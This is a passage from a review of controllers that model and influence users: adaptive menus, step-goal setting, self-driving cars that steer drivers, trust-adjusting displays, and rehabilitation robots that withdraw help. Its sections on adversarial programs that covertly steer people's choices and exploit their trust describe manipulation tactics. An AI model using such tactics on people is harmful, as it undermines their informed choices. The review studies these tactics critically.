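The feeding robot plans a few minutes ahead, whereas a controller that applies MPC to exercise acts once a day for months. Daniel Rivera, a control engineer, and Eric Hekler, a public health researcher, have worked on this application with colleagues. Their user model comes from social cognitive theory in psychology, which holds that a person's behaviour, beliefs and surroundings influence one another. In *Model Predictive Control Strategies for Optimized mHealth Interventions for Physical Activity*, El Mistiri, Rivera and colleagues express the theory as a fluid model, like the water tank in the earlier example, and use simulations of it to compare ways of setting daily step goals.

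One level in such a model represents self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do the exercise. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, who took the idea for their robots from this research, exercise raises self-efficacy, which in turn leads to more exercise. A controller that uses this model therefore benefits from setting a goal the person can reach today, because success makes tomorrow's goal easier. A goal that is too high has the opposite effect. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that fixed goals can discourage people and even reduce their activity.

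The method's main test with people is YourMove, a year-long randomised trial with 386 inactive adults, described in *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* (Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues, 2025). For each person in the treatment group, an individual experiment first provides the data for a personal model. A controller then uses this model to choose each day's step goal and the reward points for reaching it.

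A smartwatch counts steps, and short daily surveys record influences such as stress and how busy the person is. The controller compares the predicted response with the actual one and uses the difference in later decisions. For example, it may offer more points if someone begins to respond less to the goals. The personal model is therefore based on how the person responded to real goals, whereas E-MPC relies on how engaged people expect to feel.

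The comparison group receives the same watch, similar weekly messages and the same chance to earn up to 50 dollars, but its step goal and points never change. The main outcome is weekly minutes of moderate to vigorous activity, which the researchers measure with a separate device. This is a stronger test than counting how often people reach their goals, because the controller can raise that count by setting easier goals.

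The treatment group also receives a planning tool called Reflect, in which people choose exercise strategies, try them for a week and judge whether they worked. If the treatment group exercises more, the main result will not separate the controller's effect from Reflect's. Daily step counts, a secondary outcome, may help because the controller targets steps while Reflect focuses on exercise.

Kim and colleagues planned to finish collecting data in August 2025 and expected results by early 2026, but apparently have not published them yet. It is therefore unknown whether goals set by this controller make people more active than fixed goals do.

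### Planning changes to a menu

The goals and questions in these designs are visible requests, but an adaptive interface changes the tool itself, often without asking. Each change can make what the user has learned useless. Many adaptive menus move the most frequently used commands towards the top, which shortens the distance to them, but people who remembered the old positions have to search again. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi et al., 2021) describes a planner that counts this loss against a change.

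The user model keeps a memory strength for each menu item at each position where the user has selected it. The strength rises with every selection and fades over time. From these values the model predicts how long the user will take to find an item with each of three strategies:

- reading the menu from top to bottom
- checking the first item of each group and reading only the groups that look relevant
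- going straight to the remembered position

If the item isn't where the user expects it, the model adds a fixed delay for surprise and assumes slower, more careful reading afterwards. The reward for a change is the predicted reduction in selection time, weighted by how often the user needs each item.

The user's strategy is not known in advance. In its conservative setting, the planner scores each change by the strategy that gains least and adds a penalty if that strategy becomes slower. Suppose a change saves 200 milliseconds for someone who reads from the top and 100 for someone who checks groups, but adds 150 for someone who relies on memory. The average saving is 50 milliseconds, so a planner that used the average would make the change. The conservative planner would keep the menu as it is, which is always one of its options.

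A menu of 15 items with up to 8 separators allows more than 500 changes at each step, so the planner can't try every sequence of changes. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences and spends more time on the promising ones. After the user has worked with the changed menu for a session, the planner plans again from the new state, as in MPC.

In a study with 18 people, the average selection took 2,162 milliseconds with the planned menus, 2,283 with menus that never changed and 2,298 with menus ordered by frequency of use. The planned menus were about 5 per cent faster than the fixed ones, a statistically significant difference. The frequency-based menus were especially slow for items below the top three positions, where selections took 2,799 milliseconds, compared with 2,454 for the planned menus. Fifteen participants noticed that the frequency-based menus were changing,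 but only two worked out how. People described the reordering as confusing and said it kept them from remembering where items were.

The gain probably depends on how poor the original menus were. Todi and colleagues generated the starting menus at random, and participants complained that the fixed ones lacked sensible groups. A professionally organised menu would leave less to improve. The study also kept each person's pattern of use constant over three short blocks, so it did not test what happens when someone's work changes.

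Later research has tried to avoid the difficult task of writing the user model by hand. *User Agency and System Automation in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Langerak, 2024) presents adaptive interfaces that use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. The method learns the behaviour of user and interface together, without handwritten adaptation rules or data from real users. However, real people can behave differently from the user behaviour learned in simulation.

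### Who sets the target

The three designs act on different things and give the user different amounts of say.

| | Feeding robot | Walking goals | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Ask a question or stay silent | Set a step goal and reward points | Move or regroup items |
| Target | Engagement level chosen by the user | Step count based on health advice | Shorter selection time |
| Protection for the user | Penalty for excess workload | Goals kept within reach | Costs for surprise and relearning |
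| New plan | Before each attempt | Every day | After each session |

A target that the user can change lets them correct the controller, but this helps only if the target measures what the user thinks it does. Someone who sets the feeding robot's engagement target to 0.8 may want to influence how it picks up the food, but a question about the shape of a carrot can also raise the engagement level. If the target were the number of the user's decisions that affect the meal, that question would not count toward it, and the robot would have to offer real choices.

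In YourMove, researchers set the long-term target at a level with recognised health benefits, such as 8,000 steps a day. That is reasonable for people who joined a trial to become more active, though some might be content with less. In Reflect, participants instead judge each strategy for themselves. The menu planner's target is speed, and users aren't asked whether they want that. Few people would object to faster menus, but some might accept slower ones in return for a menu that never changes.

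### Which parts of the user state to limit

A designer can include a user variable as a limit or as a target. E-MPC treats workload as a limit, so it adds no penalty when a user has very little to do. The desk-delivery robot of Jorgensen and colleagues treats workload as a target of 25 per cent. In one simulation, the person began at 90 per cent and the robot moved quickly to take work away, although its own battery was low. But the objective penalises a workload of 5 per cent as much as one of 45 per cent, so the robot would also bring more work to someone who was happy to have little to do.

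E-MPC aims for a target level of engagement, so the controller avoids too much engagement as well as too little. Fang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system that tried to maximise engagement. If the feeding robot did the same, it would be rewarded for asking more questions until the workload penalty outweighed the gain in engagement. How often it disturbed the user would then depend on that penalty, regardless of how much engagement the user wanted.

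A predictive controller does not protect variables outside its objective and constraints. E-MPC, for example, does not model the user's sense of control, which the team measured only by questionnaire afterwards. Sense of control rose in that study, but the controller would have chosen the same questions if it had fallen. It also would not choose differently if users trusted the robot's questions less, which might happen once they learn what the shape questions are for.

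### How far ahead to plan

The feeding example can show how a longer horizon changes the controller's choices. If we now assume that a hard question raises workload to 0.6 only in the step when the robot asks it, a controller with a one-step horizon would choose the easy question every time, and engagement would sink towards 0.5. At that level, the objective the controller minimizes is 0.090 for another easy question and 0.111 for a hard one, so it would never return to hard questions unless the help rule forced it to.

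With a horizon of two steps, the controller compares two easy questions, which score 0.180 in total, with a hard question followed by an easy one, which score 0.143 (lower is better). It asks the hard question because the user stays more engaged in the next step too. The one-step controller counted the full workload penalty but only part of this benefit.

Menu changes raise the same issue over longer periods, since the user has to relearn the menu before saving any time. A change might slow the user by two seconds in the first session and save one second in every later session. The user would lose time over two sessions and break even over three, so only a planner that counts at least four sessions would favor the change.

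Planning further ahead takes more computation. When Todi and colleagues extended the horizon from 4 steps to 10, planning time rose from about 8 seconds to 39. Using a neural network trained to estimate the value of a menu kept planning time at about 8 seconds for every horizon, but slightly fewer adaptations succeeded in the test at 4 steps (89.6 per cent instead of 92.7).

A long plan also relies on predictions that no measurement has corrected yet. Jorgensen and colleagues limited the horizon of their eye-contact robot to about 2.7 seconds and had it replan every second, because the model assumed that the speaker's gaze would not change in the meantime. The right horizon therefore depends on how long an action takes to have its effect and how long the user model stays accurate.

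### What happens when the user model is wrong

Replanning corrected for much of the leak in the water tank because the controller measured the water level before every new plan, but E-MPC has no sensor for engagement. Suppose the easy question in the example has an impact of 0.2 for this user, not the 0.5 the controller assumes. Engagement falls to 0.564, but the controller estimates it at 0.682 and bases its next plan on that figure. If it continues with easy questions, its estimate will settle at 0.5 while the user's engagement settles at 0.2.

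Replanning cannot remove this error, because each new plan starts from the previous prediction. The user can move the slider up to make the robot involve them more, but the slider position is then a correction for a faulty model rather than a record of how engaged the user wants to be. A designer who studied the logs might mistake this correction for a change in the user's preferences. Fang and colleagues propose that future versions estimate engagement during the meal from behaviour and direct feedback.

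YourMove has better feedback because the watch records steps every day, so a bad prediction shows up within a day. The cause of the error may still be unclear. A person who misses a goal may have lost confidence, had a busy day or stopped caring about the points, and each needs a different response. The daily surveys help distinguish some of these causes if people answer accurately.

A controller can do what its model requires and still fail to produce the intended effect. In Jorgensen and colleagues' study, for instance, the robot's extra eye contact made no difference to people's ratings of connection. The team had tuned the model by intuition. The robot's eyelid motors had also burned out before the experiment, and a human operator had to signal when the speaker was looking at the robot. Many participants wanted the robot to respond to their stories with nods or sounds, but the model did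 not include these, so a longer horizon or a better optimiser would not have produced them.

One precaution is to plan with several user models, as the conservative menu planner does. This protects users whose behaviour falls within the models' range, but all three of the planner's search strategies could be wrong about someone who opens a menu just to see what is there. Another precaution is to let the user overrule the controller at any moment. Langerak describes a magnetic guidance system for a pen that plans over a receding horizon while the user can still leave the suggested path or draw at a different speed.

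An override works best when the user can tell that the controller is wrong. A person drawing a line can feel the magnet pull the pen the wrong way. The feeding robot gives no such signal, and a user who believes the robot needs information about the carrot's shape has little reason to move the slider.

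## Influence on attention, trust and choices

The feeding robot's question about the shape of a carrot draws the user's attention and may leave the user believing that the robot needs an answer, but it does not change what the user likes to eat. This is short-term influence, in which a machine changes what a person notices, believes or chooses now, while the person's values may stay the same. Showing that a person has lost a skill or that their preferences have changed requires other evidence.

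### Predicting a response and exploiting it

A user-aware controller can use its prediction of a person's response in different ways. In an invented example, a self-driving car is planning to move into a lane where another car is approaching from behind. Waiting for that car to pass would delay it by 6 seconds. If it merges at once and the other driver keeps the same speed, the gap will shrink to 5 metres, which is below the planner's 10-metre minimum. A planner that treats the driver's speed as fixed will therefore wait. A planner that models the driver's reactions predicts that the driver will brake and stay 15 metres back, so it merges. This delays the self-driving car by only 1 second and the other driver by 2.

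The planner that waits minimises the cost J(a, ŷ), where a is the car's action and ŷ is the driver's predicted behaviour, which is the same for every action. The planner that merges minimises J(a, r(a)), where r(a) is the driver's predicted response to a.

A controller exploits a response when it picks an action only because the response improves that action's score. The merging car does this, since it may merge only if the driver brakes. The desk-delivery robot also plans with the predicted response, r(a), but does not exploit it. When a person is busy, the predicted response lowers the score of making a delivery, so the robot holds the work back. Exploiting a response need not hurt anyone. For example, a walking goal can get its score from the confidence it builds in a person.

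In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner that accounted for how a car's actions would affect human drivers. Their user model was a reward function, a score for what drivers want, inferred from examples of driving. The planner assumed that the driver would do whatever scored best given the car's plan. It then chose the plan with the best predicted result for the car's own objective, which was either to make progress or to change the driver's behavior in a particular way. Although nobody had programmed the car to signal, it merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to send them into a third, and backed up slightly at a crossroads so that they would go first. A user study suggested that real people responded as planned.

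These manoeuvres do not reveal their purpose to the driver. A driver who brakes for a merging car sees the car correctly and wants the same things as before, so the result shows a change in behaviour but not necessarily in belief. Backing up at the crossroads may work differently, since a driver could take it as a sign that the car is giving way. The user model does not include such a belief, so it cannot distinguish that explanation from the simpler one that the driver now has more room. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) cites this planner and, as its title suggests, concerns traffic as a whole.

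Drivers can influence the car too. Someone who learns that self-driving cars always give way may start cutting in front of them. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats driving as a game in which each side affects the other. Solving the full game takes too long on the road, so the planner uses the value of a strategic game to guide its detailed short-range plan. It also allows for drivers who don't always make the best move.

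The car's objective determines how much it may disadvantage the driver for its own gain. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) proposes a formal measure of courtesy for such planners. In the lane example, suppose the car counts each second the driver loses as w seconds of its own. Merging then counts as 1 + 2w lost seconds and waiting counts as 6, so the car merges unless w is above 2.5. It still merges when w is 1, because the two cars together lose 3 seconds instead of 6.

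### A display that adjusts trust

A machine that gives advice can influence people by choosing how much of its evidence to show. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, using an online game in which people searched buildings for gunmen. Each mission had 15 buildings, about half of them with gunmen inside. Before entering each building, the player chose light or heavy armour with advice from a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time. A search in heavy armour took 7 seconds. In light armour it took 3 seconds if there were no gunmen and 23 if there were, because the injured player had to recover.

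The robot's display had three levels of transparency, meaning how much information it gave. At the low level, players saw only the robot's report and advice. The medium level added a bar showing the sensor reading, and the high level also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The user model had two hidden variables, trust and workload, each either high or low. The team used the games of 196 people to estimate how these states changed with the robot's advice, whether its previous advice was correct, and the transparency of the display. During play, the controller inferred trust from whether the player followed the advice and workload from how long the player took to decide. Its objective was a weighted sum of the search time that would result from the player's decisions and the time spent deciding. Players did not know how often the robot was wrong.

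Two further groups, of 100 and 97 people, played missions with fixed and adaptive displays. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive displays fell between low and high transparency on both measures. When the controller gave decisions 91 per cent of the weight, players made better decisions than with the medium display but took longer.

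The controller therefore lets a designer trade accuracy against speed, but it did not beat the best fixed display on either. A display that switched between levels at random might also have produced intermediate results. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the estimate of trust contributed. Akash and colleagues also note that they fitted the model to people whose display never changed within a mission, whereas the controller sometimes changed it rapidly, which could itself affect trust and workload.

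The controller's variable also probably does not measure trust. In the fitted model, a player with high trust follows the advice 97.9 per cent of the time and a player with low trust 0.3 per cent, so "trust" means almost the same thing as following the advice. A cautious player who wears heavy armour into every building would appear to trust the robot whenever it advised heavy armour and to distrust it whenever it advised light. The study shows that the display affected decisions and response times, but it gives much weaker evidence about what players believed.

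### Raising trust and calibrating it

Trust is calibrated when a person's confidence in a machine matches how reliable the machine is. Raising trust improves calibration only if the person trusts the machine too little. The difference between raising trust and calibrating it is easy to calculate from the costs in the armour game.

If the robot advises light armour and is right with probability p, a player who obeys needs 3p + 23(1 − p) = 23 − 20p seconds on average. A player who wears heavy armour always needs 7 seconds.

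| Reliability of the advice | Average time if the player obeys | Time in heavy armour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 s | 7 s |
| 70% | 9 s | 7 s |
| 80% | 7 s | 7 s |
| 90% | 5 s | 7 s |

At the robot's actual reliability of 70 per cent, players should ignore this advice. A player who follows it half the time averages 8 seconds per building. If a friendlier display persuaded that player to follow it 90 per cent of the time, the average would rise to 8.8 seconds. With a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same increase in trust would cut the average from 6 seconds to 5.2. A controller whose objective was to get its advice accepted would use the friendlier display in both cases.

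The right response also depends on the advice. When the robot recommends heavy armour, a player loses 7 seconds by obeying and 17 on average by disobeying, so even a player who knows the robot is wrong three times in ten should obey. Judged by time lost, players were right to follow this advice, although Akash and colleagues describe their very high rate of trust after it as over-trust and attribute it to caution. A calibrated player can believe both kinds of advice are 70 per cent reliable and still follow only one of them.

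Akash and colleagues' objective rewards good decisions instead of trust itself. When the robot advises wearing light armour, the objective favours low trust. Two of their three control policies switch to the high-transparency display when the estimated probability of trust is very high, and in most situations that display is the most likely to turn trust into distrust. So the controller sometimes gives people evidence to make them doubt the robot.

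Evidence can help a player judge individual pieces of advice, as well as lower trust in general. If the thermal images let a player spot every mistake the robot made, the player would wear light armour in the empty half of the buildings and heavy armour in the rest, for an average of 5 seconds. With a robot that is 70 per cent reliable, the best average for any fixed level of trust is 7 seconds. The user model omits this benefit because the modelled user's chance of following advice depends on the trust state, not on whether that piece of advice is right.

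Reading the images also takes time. In the model, players decide in about 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3 seconds when it is high, so the extra thinking could cancel out the whole 2-second saving. When the controller gave decisions and response time equal weight, it never used the high-transparency display.

### Time pressure during arithmetic

Attention is harder to control than advice-taking because the same signal can sharpen or disturb it. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, Xu and Zhang (2023) tested a controller designed to speed people up by showing a progress bar during some arithmetic questions. Each question asked whether the difference between two two-digit numbers was divisible by a third number. The bar grew by one unit per second and reset every five seconds. It conveyed urgency but did not change the task.

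Testing thousands of strategies on real people would have taken too long, so Xu and Zhang first trained a simulated user on 25,000 answers from an earlier experiment. It combined a standard model of decision-making, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, with a prediction of how long each question would take without the bar. For every fifth of a second, a learned component estimated whether the bar sped up or slowed down the build-up of evidence. The simulated user's response times were off by about 30 per cent on average.

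The team trained the controller on this simulated user. The controller received the overall average response time and the last ten response times, then chose whether to show the bar with the next question. Its objective was to speed up answers over the whole session, whereas the simpler attention aids that Xu and Zhang call myopic intervene when attention drops. The team left accuracy out of the objective because they had told people to put accuracy first and expected the bar to have little effect on it.

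The team recruited 80 people and analysed the data of 79. Everyone answered 100 questions without the bar and 100 with either the trained controller or a random rule deciding when to show it. The random rule showed it half the time. Half of each group did the session without the bar first. People with the trained controller answered 0.297 seconds faster than in their own session without the bar, and people with the random rule answered 0.094 seconds faster. The difference between the groups, about 0.2 seconds, was statistically significant (p = 0.014). In relative terms, response times fell by 5.3 per cent with the controller and 1.1 per cent with the random rule. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy changed.

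Random timing was a demanding comparison, since it had done better in the earlier experiment than no bar, a constant bar or a simple rule based on performance. But the trained controller also showed the bar a different number of times than random timing did. It showed the bar for more than half of the questions in the first fifth of the session, then cut back sharply and slowly increased it again. Perhaps that schedule would have helped everyone equally, even without adapting to the individual. The experiment could have tested this by giving each person in a comparison group the exact sequence of bars that the controller had chosen for someone else.

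Xu and Zhang describe the result as an improvement in cognition, but they measured speed. People may have answered faster because they concentrated better, or because they stopped double-checking answers that were already right. The two groups did not differ in how their ratings of their own attention and anxiety changed. People gave each rating only once after each session, on a seven-point scale, but the attention scale was at least sensitive enough to detect tiredness, because people rated their attention lower in whichever session came later. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that people answered faster, but no evidence that their attention improved.

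The bar was in plain view and still influenced participants. They knew that missing the five-second mark carried no penalty, yet many tried to finish before the bar filled up. Some said this made them more stressed.

### Programs trained to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs, which they call adversaries, to steer people through the rewards and signals of a task. This steering is much harder to spot than the purpose of the progress bar. The user model was a small neural network that predicted a person's next choice from earlier choices, rewards and signals. They fitted it to data from people who had done the task without an adversary, then trained each adversary on the model before using it with real people.

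| Task | People behind the user model | People tested | What the adversary optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the left or right square | 484 | 157 | Choices of one target square |
| Press a key for one signal, hold back for another | 770 | 139 | Errors |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 | Its own earnings |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 155 | Equal earnings |

In the task with squares, people made 100 choices and earned a cent for every smiley face. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so neither was better overall. But people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square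 and see them.

The second task had 350 signals, and people had to avoid pressing the key for one in ten of them. The adversary could only change the order of the signals, and it did not observe the person. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had learned to place more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were already more likely to slip, so it did not need to make anyone less attentive to cause more errors.

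In the investment game, people received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. The version that maximised its own earnings returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random shares. It miscalibrated people's trust by giving them early reason to trust a partner that later returned little or nothing.

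The version designed to equalize earnings also began with generous repayments to attract larger investments, but it used those investments to leave a smaller gap between its total and the person's than random repayments did. Both versions exploited people's tendency to invest more after a good return, and their outcomes differed because they had different objectives.

Dezfouli and colleagues recorded people's choices but did not ask what they believed. The 70 per cent figure could reflect a mistaken belief that one square produced smiley faces more often, or a habit of pressing the side that had produced them before. Asking participants at the end which square had produced smiley faces more often could have helped to separate the two explanations. Neither involves a change in values, since people presumably wanted smiley faces throughout. The paper does not say whether participants knew that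 a program was arranging the task against them.

The adversary's influence depended heavily on its user model. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm achieved only 58.1 per cent when tested on the model of human choices, while one trained on that model reached 76.4 per cent. The second adversary reached 70 per cent against people, so simulation somewhat overstated its power. Dezfouli and colleagues think this may be partly because the model and the test drew on different groups of people.

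### How far the results extend

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate influence because they remove the usual reasons to resist it. Participants have no prior opinion about two squares, lose only a cent for a wrong choice, and cannot consult a friend or second source. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, people nearly always chose the better option when the rewards were far apart, so influence should be weaker when one option is clearly better.

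The result with the squares is at least repeatable. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a later competition in which 3,521 people made 100 choices between two options, again with 25 rewards on each side, without knowing that an algorithm was placing the rewards. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the developers of one entry, reports that people facing their algorithm chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the share Dezfouli and colleagues had found.

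That algorithm was a hand-written rule. It rewarded the target in a regular pattern with gradually longer pauses, and interrupted the pattern when the person chose the other side. Its success suggests that strong influence in such a task doesn't require a learned user model. The organisers nevertheless conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) that quantitative models of choice shaped behaviour more successfully than psychological principles. The accounts also disagree about which entry won. *Behind RaCaS* claims the best result of any entry, while Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule used a computational model called CATIE.

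The competition repeated the laboratory result with more people but did not test it outside the laboratory. It used the same kind of task and recruited participants on the same online platform, so it supports the size of the effect only for choices between equal options with small rewards. None of the four experiments in this section followed people in their own cars or jobs. *Enabling Human-Aware Autonomy Through Cognitive Modeling and Feedback Control* (Jain, Reid and colleagues, 2023) still described research on trust and workload in closed loops as nascent. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* offers some indirect field evidence from traffic, finding that courtesy helps explain the recorded paths of human drivers. This suggests that drivers on real roads already consider their effects on each other, but it does not measure how much a machine could influence them.

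Laboratory tasks can also understate influence. The adversary with the squares had to reward both sides equally, had only 100 choices to work with, and used one model for everybody. A commercial system does not have these limits and may observe the same person for years. Finding out how these differences balance out requires a way to recognise steering when it happens. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, write that no practical method exists for detecting reward schedules that covertly steer users. They propose an audit based on networks with four hidden units, small enough for a person to inspect.

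## Effects on skill and reliance

Help with a task can leave people less capable, because people learn a task largely by doing it, and a machine that does the work removes the practice. In Shen and colleagues' racing study, for instance, the benefit of full steering assistance disappeared when people drove alone. Influencing a person's choice, by contrast, doesn't necessarily make them less capable.

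### A two-line model of skill and help

A very simple model shows the conflict. Suppose a task takes 10 units of work, and skill and help are measured in the same units:

performance = skill + help (up to a maximum of 10)

next skill = ½ · skill + ½ · (10 − help)

The work the machine leaves to the person, 10 − help, represents the person's own effort. In each session, skill moves halfway towards that amount. Someone with a skill of 5 who gets 5 units of help performs perfectly and stays at 5. With 8 units of help, they still perform perfectly, but their skill falls to 3.5.

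Suppose a controller chooses the help for one practice session, and the person then does the task once without the machine. The controller minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls from 10. A short-horizon controller counts only the practice session, while a long-horizon controller also counts the unaided attempt.

| Help in practice | Shortfall in practice | Skill afterwards | Shortfall alone | Short-horizon cost | Long-horizon cost |
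|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 31.25 |

The short-horizon controller gives 5 units of help. The long-horizon controller gives 3, which is the best of all possible amounts, including those not in the table. With less help, the user does worse in the practice session but better in the session alone.

The longer horizon protects skill only because the person does the second session alone. If the machine were available both times, the long-horizon controller would give 5 units in each session for a total cost of zero, and the person would never improve. A designer who wants users to keep their skill therefore has to include that skill in the objective, either by counting unaided performance or by penalizing help.

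Research on recovery from stroke uses similar models with measured quantities. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes one in which people adjust their muscle force from one movement to the next to limit a combination of error and effort. *Computational neurorehabilitation* describes another, which uses records of patients' performance and of the help a robot gave them. The two-line model is cruder than either. It assumes that people always learn most with no help, which is doubtful for someone who cannot begin the movement or who gives up.

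### Robots that withdraw their help

Therapy robots move or support the limbs of people who are relearning a movement after an injury to the brain or spinal cord. According to *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, the reasons for physical help include showing the patient how to move better and increasing motivation. But patients may respond by doing less themselves. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls this slacking and defines it as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement errors are small. He compares it with stroke patients' tendency to avoid using their weak hand, which constraint-induced therapy counters by having them wear a mitt on the good one.

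Many therapists try to give patients the least help that lets them complete a movement, a principle called assist-as-needed. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a controller for this from a model of how people learn. Their robot pushed a healthy walker's leg upwards during each step on a treadmill, to imitate an impairment. The walker had to learn to counteract the push, and the robot could help by cancelling part of it. The controller minimised

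J = ½ · (next error)² + ½ · λ · (next help)²

where the error is the difference between the actual and desired step height, help is measured as a force and λ sets the cost of helping. The user model and the resulting control law are

u_next = f_H · u − g_H · e

R_next = f_R · R − g · e + c

Here u is the walker's muscle force, R is the robot's help and e is the error in the present step. The gains g_H and g set how strongly each side responds to the error, and c is a correction for the known push. The forgetting factors, f_H for the walker and f_R for the robot, set how much of the present force each side keeps when there is no error.

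The penalty on helping makes the robot's help fade faster than the walker's muscle force, because f_R = f_H / (1 + λK²). Here f_R and f_H are the fractions of help and muscle force that remain after each step without error, and K is the stiffness of the leg. With the team's average values, f_H is 0.76 and f_R is 0.40. After three steps without error, the walker would still use 44 per cent of the original muscle force, but the robot would give only 6 per cent of its original help. If the walker then made a large error, the help would increase again. The controller plans only one step ahead. It withdraws help because of the penalty and does not have to predict the walker's later skill.

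Emken and colleagues tested what people had learned by switching off the push without warning. Walkers who had learned to counteract it then misjudged the next step, and the size of this after-effect showed how much they had learned.

| Version of the controller | Walkers | Robot's help after practice | After-effect compared with unaided learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original control law | 10 | Small, but never zero | Slightly smaller, not statistically significant |
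| Ignores the walker's normal variation | 10 | Fades to zero | No significant difference |
| Forgets too slowly (f_R = 0.90) | 4 | Cancels 62 to 117 per cent of the push | Significantly smaller |

The original control law began helping at errors much smaller than those walkers made without help. The help never faded completely because people's steps always vary a little and the robot treated this variation as error. The second version solved this by giving little weight to errors within each person's usual range. In the third version, the robot took over most or all of the work, and people learned less.

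Only four people tried the slow-forgetting robot. All ten participants were healthy adults who adapted within tens of steps, whereas rehabilitation takes months. Emken and colleagues also acknowledge that assistance may slow learning, since it exposes people to the difficulty only gradually. They suggest that amplifying errors may teach faster than reducing them when large errors are safe and don't discourage people.

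Wolbrecht, Reinkensmeyer and colleagues used the same idea with stroke survivors. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* explains that their first controller learned how much force each person lacked, and that participants let it supply most of the force for lifting the arm. When the team added a forgetting term, participants made more effort and the tracking error rose only slightly. This result doesn't show whether the extra effort improved recovery.

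The evidence on recovery is mixed. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis of clinical data by Casadio and Sanguineti, in which patients who slacked more recovered less. This correlation might arise because patients with more severe injuries both slack more and recover less. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than a comparison therapy. One used an early walking robot whose designers had not actively addressed slacking, and the other used a robot that moved people's wrists while they remained passive.

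Other results are less favourable to withdrawing help. *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* describes a randomised trial of a hand robot with 13 stroke patients over 15 sessions. Seven received help throughout, and six practised without help for the first half of the treatment. The group with constant help improved more on two of the three clinical tests, by 5.3 points against 2.8 on one and 9.1 against 5.8 on the other. However, patients in that group were on average 14 months past their strokes, compared with 58 months in the other group, so the difference may not be due to the help.

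Patients also do not always slack when a robot helps them. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, two patients used a robot that gave more help when their movements became less smooth. The help would have increased if they had begun to slack, but it did not increase over five trials. *Patient performance assessment methods for upper extremity rehabilitation in assist-as-needed therapy strategies* reviews another study, in which 12 stroke patients received robotic therapy with error-based help and 12 others received the same amount of conventional training. Both groups improved significantly, but the study cannot show whether withdrawing help mattered because it had no group whose robot never reduced its help.

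A controller that uses only the movement error may miss slacking, a drop in the user's effort, because the robot's extra force keeps the error small. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking* (Kim, Moon and Choi, 2026) addresses this with an MPC controller that weights the robot's help and the user's force separately. When the researchers fed it an artificial input in which the user's contribution fell to 45 per cent, the user's share in the controller's calculation was 0.28, compared with 0.60 for an error-based controller and 0.54 for one with a forgetting factor. This made the drop in effort easier to detect, but no patient took part in the comparison, so it doesn't show that people would work harder with the new controller.

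### Interfaces that learn along with the user

The treadmill robot's parameters stayed fixed while the walker learned, but in a co-adaptive interface the machine adapts too. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues studied 14 people who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Electrodes on the skin recorded the muscle activity, and a program called a decoder turned it into cursor movement. The decoder kept adjusting its settings while the person learned to control the cursor.

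The team treated user and decoder as two players in a game. Each reduces its own cost, which combines the tracking error with a penalty on that player's effort. In the simplest version, the target is at 1, the user responds with muscle activity E, and the decoder multiplies this by D to place the cursor at E · D:

user's cost = (1 − E · D)² + λ_E · E²

decoder's cost = (1 − E · D)² + λ_D · D²

The model predicts that the pair will settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can lower its cost by changing alone. If both penalties are 0.25, E and D both settle at 0.87 and the cursor reaches 0.75. Reducing the decoder's penalty to 0.04 raises D to 1.5, lowers E to 0.6, and brings the cursor to 0.9. Performance improves while the user does less, much as in slacking. A higher decoder penalty has the opposite effect and, within limits, draws more muscle activity from the user. Sam Burden,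 one of the study's senior authors, suggests using this in rehabilitation to elicit muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*).

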